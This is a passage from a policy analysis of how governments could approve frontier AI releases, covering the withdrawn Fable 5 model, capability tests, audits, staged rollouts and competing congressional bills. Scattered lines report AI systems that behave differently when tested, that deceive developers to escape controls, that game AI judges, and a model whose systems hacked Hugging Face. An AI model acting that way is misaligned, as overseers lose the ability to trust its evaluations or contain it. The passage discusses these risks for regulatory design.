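Equal treatment is the hardest to judge. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive when it came out. These events make it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but they don't prove that officials invented the danger. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general.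 But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a ban after launch. The administration never explained why it treated them differently, apart from Sacks's claim that Anthropic had refused to cooperate.

### What published criteria would fix

Some of these problems would exist under any sign-off system. The public has to wait for the product, even if only for 12 days, and reviewers can miss things. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Officials still learned of the jailbreak that worried them only after the launch.

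Requiring sign-off also gives officials bargaining power, which was Epstein's old complaint about permits. On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised it earlier access to future models, dedicated research teams and a significant amount of computing power. Anthropic made these promises to an agency that had just shown it could switch off the company's best product, though they may all be good ideas, and the company had worked with federal testers for nearly two years. Published criteria would leave officials less to bargain over, though probably still something.

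The other problems came mainly from the lack of published criteria. Without them, developers can't prepare to meet the standard, competitors can't tell whether officials applied it equally, and judges have little to measure a decision against. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government oversight of truly dangerous models but calls this approach the worst version of licensing, because officials had no agreed thresholds and acted after the model was in use.

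The government has fair reasons to keep its tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass published tests and foreign spies could learn what the United States can detect. It also should not publish a working jailbreak. But it could say which kinds of harm it tests for, how long a review may last, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it.

Anthropic has proposed a scale for scoring the severity of jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it needs and how easily people can find it. With such a scale, officials could have published Fable 5's score in June without revealing the technique. Anthropic has an interest in how the scale is designed, since by its own account Amazon's jailbreak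 would have scored low on the first factor. The government should therefore set the scale itself or have independent experts do it.

The sudden interruption is a separate problem from approval. If Fable 5 had launched under a self-executing approval and met every condition, officials would still have needed a way to stop it once they believed its safeguards had failed. SB 53 relies on fines, which can't protect anyone during an emergency. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Bills now before Congress would let the government block dangerous models.

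Such a power needs to work quickly. In Texas, suspending a robotaxi fleet for dangerous driving could take 34 days, while Anthropic shut off both models within hours of the Commerce Department's letter. A statute could keep that speed and still require officials to give the company written reasons immediately, hold a hearing within a few days, and publish a summary after the company fixes the flaw.

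## Can release conditions for AI be written and checked in advance?

When officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, they had published no standard for the company to meet. A self-executing approval needs a published standard before launch, and the standard must be clear enough for a company to know whether it has complied. Vent heights and refrigerators' electricity use were easy to check, but equivalents for a general-purpose AI model are harder to find.

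A usable condition should be:

- measurable, so that two competent checkers get the same answer;
- linked to harm, so that models that fail it are more dangerous than models that pass;
- stable, so that a pass means roughly the same thing a year later; and
- hard to game, so that the cheapest way to pass is to make the model safer.

Four conditions come up often in AI proposals. The ratings below are judgments, not measurements.

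| Condition | Measurable | Linked to harm | Stable | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a dangerous-capability test | If the rule fixes attempts and tools | Strongly for high scores, weakly for low ones | No | If the tasks stay secret |
| Security standard | Mostly | For theft and escapes | For a while | If someone attempts a theft |
| Completed outside audit | Yes | Only if a model can fail it | Yes | Not if the company picks the auditor |
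| Staged rollout with incident limits | If "incident" is well defined | Yes | Yes | Not if only the company counts |

### Dangerous-capability scores

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do harmful work, such as breaking into a computer network. A rule might let a company release any model that completes fewer than 10% of the test's tasks.

The score depends heavily on how the testers run the test. A model that succeeds at a certain break-in 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Real attackers can keep trying, so the rule has to specify the number of attempts. It also has to specify which tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on.

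A high score is much better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have had too little time or the wrong tools. Despite thousands of hours of testing, officials learned of Fable 5's jailbreak only after the model's launch, and OpenAI had no definitive test of whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods. Some models also recognize when they are being tested and may behave differently in ordinary use.

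These cases are too few to show how often tests mislead, but they suggest that using a capability test to trigger closer review of a model is safer than using one to end review.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Anthropic's draft federal bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, objected that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will exceed any fixed threshold. Training compute is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

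### Security standards

A security standard would mainly protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. The standard might require that no employee acting alone can copy the weights and that the company log all access to them. An inspector could check both in a day. Lawmakers could build on existing frameworks for frontier AI, most of which include security measures, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

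A company can have excellent written security rules and still be vulnerable to theft of its model weights. A better release condition would be that an outside team, given 30 days and a fixed budget, tried to steal the weights and failed. This test would also go out of date more slowly than a list of approved security products, because the team could use whatever tools attackers had at the time.

Security can't stop a paying customer from misusing a model, so it is never enough by itself. It also has to start before release. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its systems hacked Hugging Face.

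### Outside audits

Confirming that an audit took place is easy but provides little information about the model. Under New York City's hiring law, an employer can comply even if the audit's results are terrible. An audit of a frontier model would need a list of findings that block the model's release.

The choice of auditor also matters, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, expects auditors who certify themselves to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The FRONTIER Act, which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in July, would instead have the government license auditors.

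Andrew Freedman, whose organization Fathom promotes independent verifiers, is more optimistic about competition. He argues in a statement from Capitol Releases that fixed rules won't work because the technology changes too fast, and that competing verifiers will do better if they are accountable for real-world outcomes. That condition would be hard to meet because catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could work for years before a bad outcome exposed it.

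The trade group NetChoice says aggressive audits and data-sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidentiality rules can reduce that risk, and regulators already handle secret chemical formulas and aircraft designs.

### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, a company starts with a small group of users and expands only if the number of incidents stays below a limit. The evidence comes from real use, a major advantage over laboratory tests.

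Rare harms are difficult to rule out in advance, as in Utah's prescribing pilot. If the first stage covers a million conversations without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million. At a billion conversations a month after full release, that rate would mean about 3,000 serious incidents a month.

Counting near misses would make it easier to detect a change in the rate of serious incidents. Suppose a model causes one serious incident per million conversations, and its safeguards catch 100 dangerous actions for every one that does damage. A first stage of a million conversations would produce about 100 near misses, enough to notice if an update doubled the rate. The rule would need to define "incident" to include events without harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 did not require actual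 harm, but left out models that deceive their developers to escape controls, which state laws cover. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats "critical incident" as hard to define.

A company that counts its own incidents has an incentive to undercount them. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill would have required reports within 72 hours and covered some events that caused no harm. A regulator would still depend on the company to notice these events. Attackers might also wait to misuse a model until it is available to everyone. Staged release doesn't work for open-weight models, because the first users can copy the model and share it.

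### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier models. Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was no longer formally on the bill. Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Anthropic had also circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October.

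| | MONITOR | Revised FRONTIER | SAFE AI draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets safety standards | The new regulator | No binding federal standards | The government | Nobody in government |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Must release wait? | Yes, for approval | No license needed | Yes, for government testing | No |
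| Who can stop a model | The government | The government | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if Commerce asks |

MONITOR is a sign-off system, while FRONTIER is closest to a self-executing approval. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July version. A developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities and risks before or when it released the model, and could black out trade secrets. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier, and a violation could cost up to $1 million a day. Officials could issue emergency orders, which the company could challenge in an expedited hearing and in court.

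The SAFE AI draft would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Maloy also sponsors the FREE Act, which would approve many federal permits by default. Her two positions are consistent if she thinks frontier models are more dangerous and varied than most things that need a permit. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she says companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use.

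The bills also differ in how soon their protections would start. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this draft the strongest of the three but consider the delay its biggest problem. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

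An order to stop a model works only if the company can carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This requirement would suit almost any of the approval systems above.

### Anthropic's draft

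Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court to block a dangerous model. The department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

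According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft bill would let the government act only against imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

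After the June directive, Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved. A court would have made officials defend their claims about the jailbreak. But if the danger had been real, attackers could have used the model during the case. The July FRONTIER Act put the emergency order first and the hearing soon after, which protects the public until then and still gives the company a chance to contest the order.

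The rest of the draft is harder to defend, because it would ban federal standards and let evaluators certify themselves, which would leave nobody with the authority to say what a proper evaluation is. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

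### Other proposals

OpenAI published a blueprint in June that proposes default approval, under which developers could release a model if the government agency missed its review deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the agency could then hold back only as many models as it has staff to review. The institute also questions the plan to build a private industry of assessors from scratch, arguing that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent.

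In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block some models, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Unlike the three bills above, their bill would override state laws. Democrats take over Congress in January, which could change the terms and the people in charge.

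Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, set out six principles for AI law in October, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Principles are much less specific than conditions a company could test itself against. In response, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law will help only if it replaces the patchwork of state rules.

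In a letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations take the opposite view on state laws, asking Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. They also want the government to write the standards. They argue that AI companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and that outsiders can't tell whether the companies follow their own commitments. Preset release conditions could meet the demand for government standards, as long as officials wrote them.

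### The case for preset conditions

The simplest argument for preset release conditions is predictability. The current federal review framework is unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it isn't clear which models it covers. A company can't plan a launch around a rule it hasn't seen. But an agency can provide that predictability by publishing its criteria while still requiring a sign-off. Preset conditions add certainty about the date. EPA's chemical reviews had both criteria and a 90-day deadline, and most still ran late.

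Preset conditions also save reviewers' time, which matters a great deal for wetlands because the Army Corps handles tens of thousands of projects a year. The time saved matters less for frontier models because there are so few of them, but reviewers would run seriously short of time if the rules covered every company that adapts a model for its own product.

A third advantage is that fixed conditions leave officials less room for favoritism. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, with no public standard that either side could cite. A fixed condition would have applied equally to OpenAI and its competitors. Politics can still influence the process when lobbyists help write the conditions or when officials decide whom to investigate, but reporters and judges can compare those decisions with the written rule.

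Smaller firms may gain the most. If an application costs $2 million to prepare, that is 4% of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 million and 0.02% for one that earns $10 billion. The July FRONTIER Act therefore set requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But danger depends on the model, so a small company with a very capable model should face the same tests as a large one, although the government could pay for them.

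### The case against

Preset conditions can cover only dangers that someone foresaw. A model might pass every test for hacking and biology and then cause harm in a way nobody tested. An official with discretion could spot such a danger, but often doesn't. FAA engineers didn't recognize the danger of Boeing's flight control software, and FDA reviewers cleared metal hips that later failed. Discretion gives some protection against unknown risks, but either system needs a power to stop the model after launch.

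The most serious objection to preset release conditions is that some harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, a stolen copy of a closed one, or a pathogen made with a model's help. If a later check prevents none of the damage, the preset conditions have to be nearly perfect, and today's capability tests are not. Delay may also cause lasting harm, for instance if hospitals wait for a model that would have found flaws in their systems before attackers did. That is a fair argument for fast release when a model helps defenders much more than attackers, but not when a single misuse could kill thousands of people.

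Rules also become outdated quickly, and a threshold written into a statute stays there until Congress changes it. Nat Purser of AVERI criticized Anthropic's draft on this point, arguing that a federal system that overrides state laws must be able to "evolve in time". The usual remedy is for Congress to write the categories and let an agency update the numbers after public comment. Each threshold could also expire after a year unless the agency renewed it, so that an old number would not stay in force through neglect.

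### Automating the checks

AI may be able to do some of this work. Researchers at the Institute for Law and AI have proposed letting AI systems handle much of companies' regulatory compliance, which would make strict rules cheaper to follow. An agency could use similar tools to read companies' filings.

Software is well suited to checking that a filing is complete and consistent. A simple program could have flagged the missing risk tiers in OpenAI's safety reports on the day the company published each report. It could also recalculate a test score from the raw logs, or confirm that the model on sale is the version the company tested.

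An AI reviewer may not be able to tell whether the logs are genuine. It would probably have noticed that the alarm clock Energy Star approved ran on gasoline, but it would not have known that the manufacturer didn't exist. Companies could also learn to write filings that an AI reviewer rates highly, much as a medical AI model can learn to give answers that an AI judge rates highly but that don't help patients.

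The safest arrangement would have the agency's software run secret tasks on the company's model through a secure connection and record the results itself, so the company could not edit them. People would still have to choose the tasks and interpret odd results. They should also repeat a random sample of the software's checks by hand, since a flaw in the software would affect every company.

### An illustration with three tiers

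The kind of approval can depend on the level of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a public hazard scale for AI, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biology laboratories. The illustrative design below uses the same idea, and all its numbers are invented.

Each company runs a government test of 200 hacking tasks and 200 biology tasks. The model gets ten attempts at each task, with its safeguards off. Its worse score determines its tier.

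| | Low tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Entire margin of error below 10% | Everything in between | 40% or more |
| Before launch | File the scores and a signed statement | File full results and a security test, then wait up to 30 days | Apply and wait for a yes |
| If the agency is late | No wait to begin with | Launch to at most 100,000 users until the review ends | No launch, but a court can order a decision |
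| Cost of the delay | None | $20 million | $500 million |
| Harm that justifies the delay | None needed | $2.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Releases a year | 360 | 32 | 8 |
| Agency work | 10 days each for a random 5% | 40 days each | 300 days each |

The harm figures come from the earlier comparison of sign-off with later checks. They assume that 2% of releases are bad and that review prevents an extra 40% of the harm a bad release would do. In the top tier, waiting costs $500 million, so sign-off breaks even if a bad release would do $62.5 billion of harm (2% × 40% × $62.5 billion = $500 million). If 10% of top-tier releases were bad, the break-even harm would fall to $12.5 billion. Sign-off for a valuable product therefore makes sense only when the potential harm is very large, which is why the top tier is small.

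The agency would need about 18 full-time reviewers, compared with about 545 if all 400 releases got the 300-day review. But if every middle-tier model improved enough to reach the top tier, that tier alone would need about 55 reviewers, so the agency would have to hire more reviewers or revise the thresholds as models improved.

For example, a company's first model might complete 10 of the 200 hacking tasks and fewer in biology. Its score is 5%, with a margin of error from about 3% to 9%, so the company files and launches the same day. The next version completes 16 hacking tasks. Its score of 8% is still under the limit, but the top of its margin of error is 13%, which is over the limit, so the model enters the middle tier and the 30-day clock starts. The uncertainty counts against the company, which can reduce it by paying for a longer test.

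Some events would move a model up regardless of its score:

- The company wants to release the weights of a middle-tier model, which nobody could take back.
- The model causes a serious incident, or a near miss shows an ability that the test missed.
- The company weakens a safeguard that the agency relied on.

Small updates to a model in the middle or top tier could go ahead under a plan the agency had authorized in advance, as with medical devices.

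A model could also move down if the agency found that other widely available models gave attackers the same help, since holding one model back would then achieve little. Anthropic said that other widely available models gave the same help as the Fable 5 jailbreak. The agency would have to make the finding itself and keep comparing models with a fixed baseline. Otherwise each release could be used to justify a slightly more dangerous one, much as the clearance of each metal hip helped the next one win clearance.

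The weakest point is the line between the low and middle tiers, because the company runs the low-tier test itself. It could test its model carelessly, report a score of 5% instead of 12%, and avoid a 30-day delay that costs $20 million. If the agency rechecks 5% of models at random, the penalty must exceed $400 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. The July FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $1 million a day would total only $365 million after a full year. The agency could instead recheck half of the models with reported scores between 5% and 10%, where cheating is most tempting. The penalty would then have to exceed only $40 million, and if 40 models a year fell in that range, the checks would require about one more reviewer.
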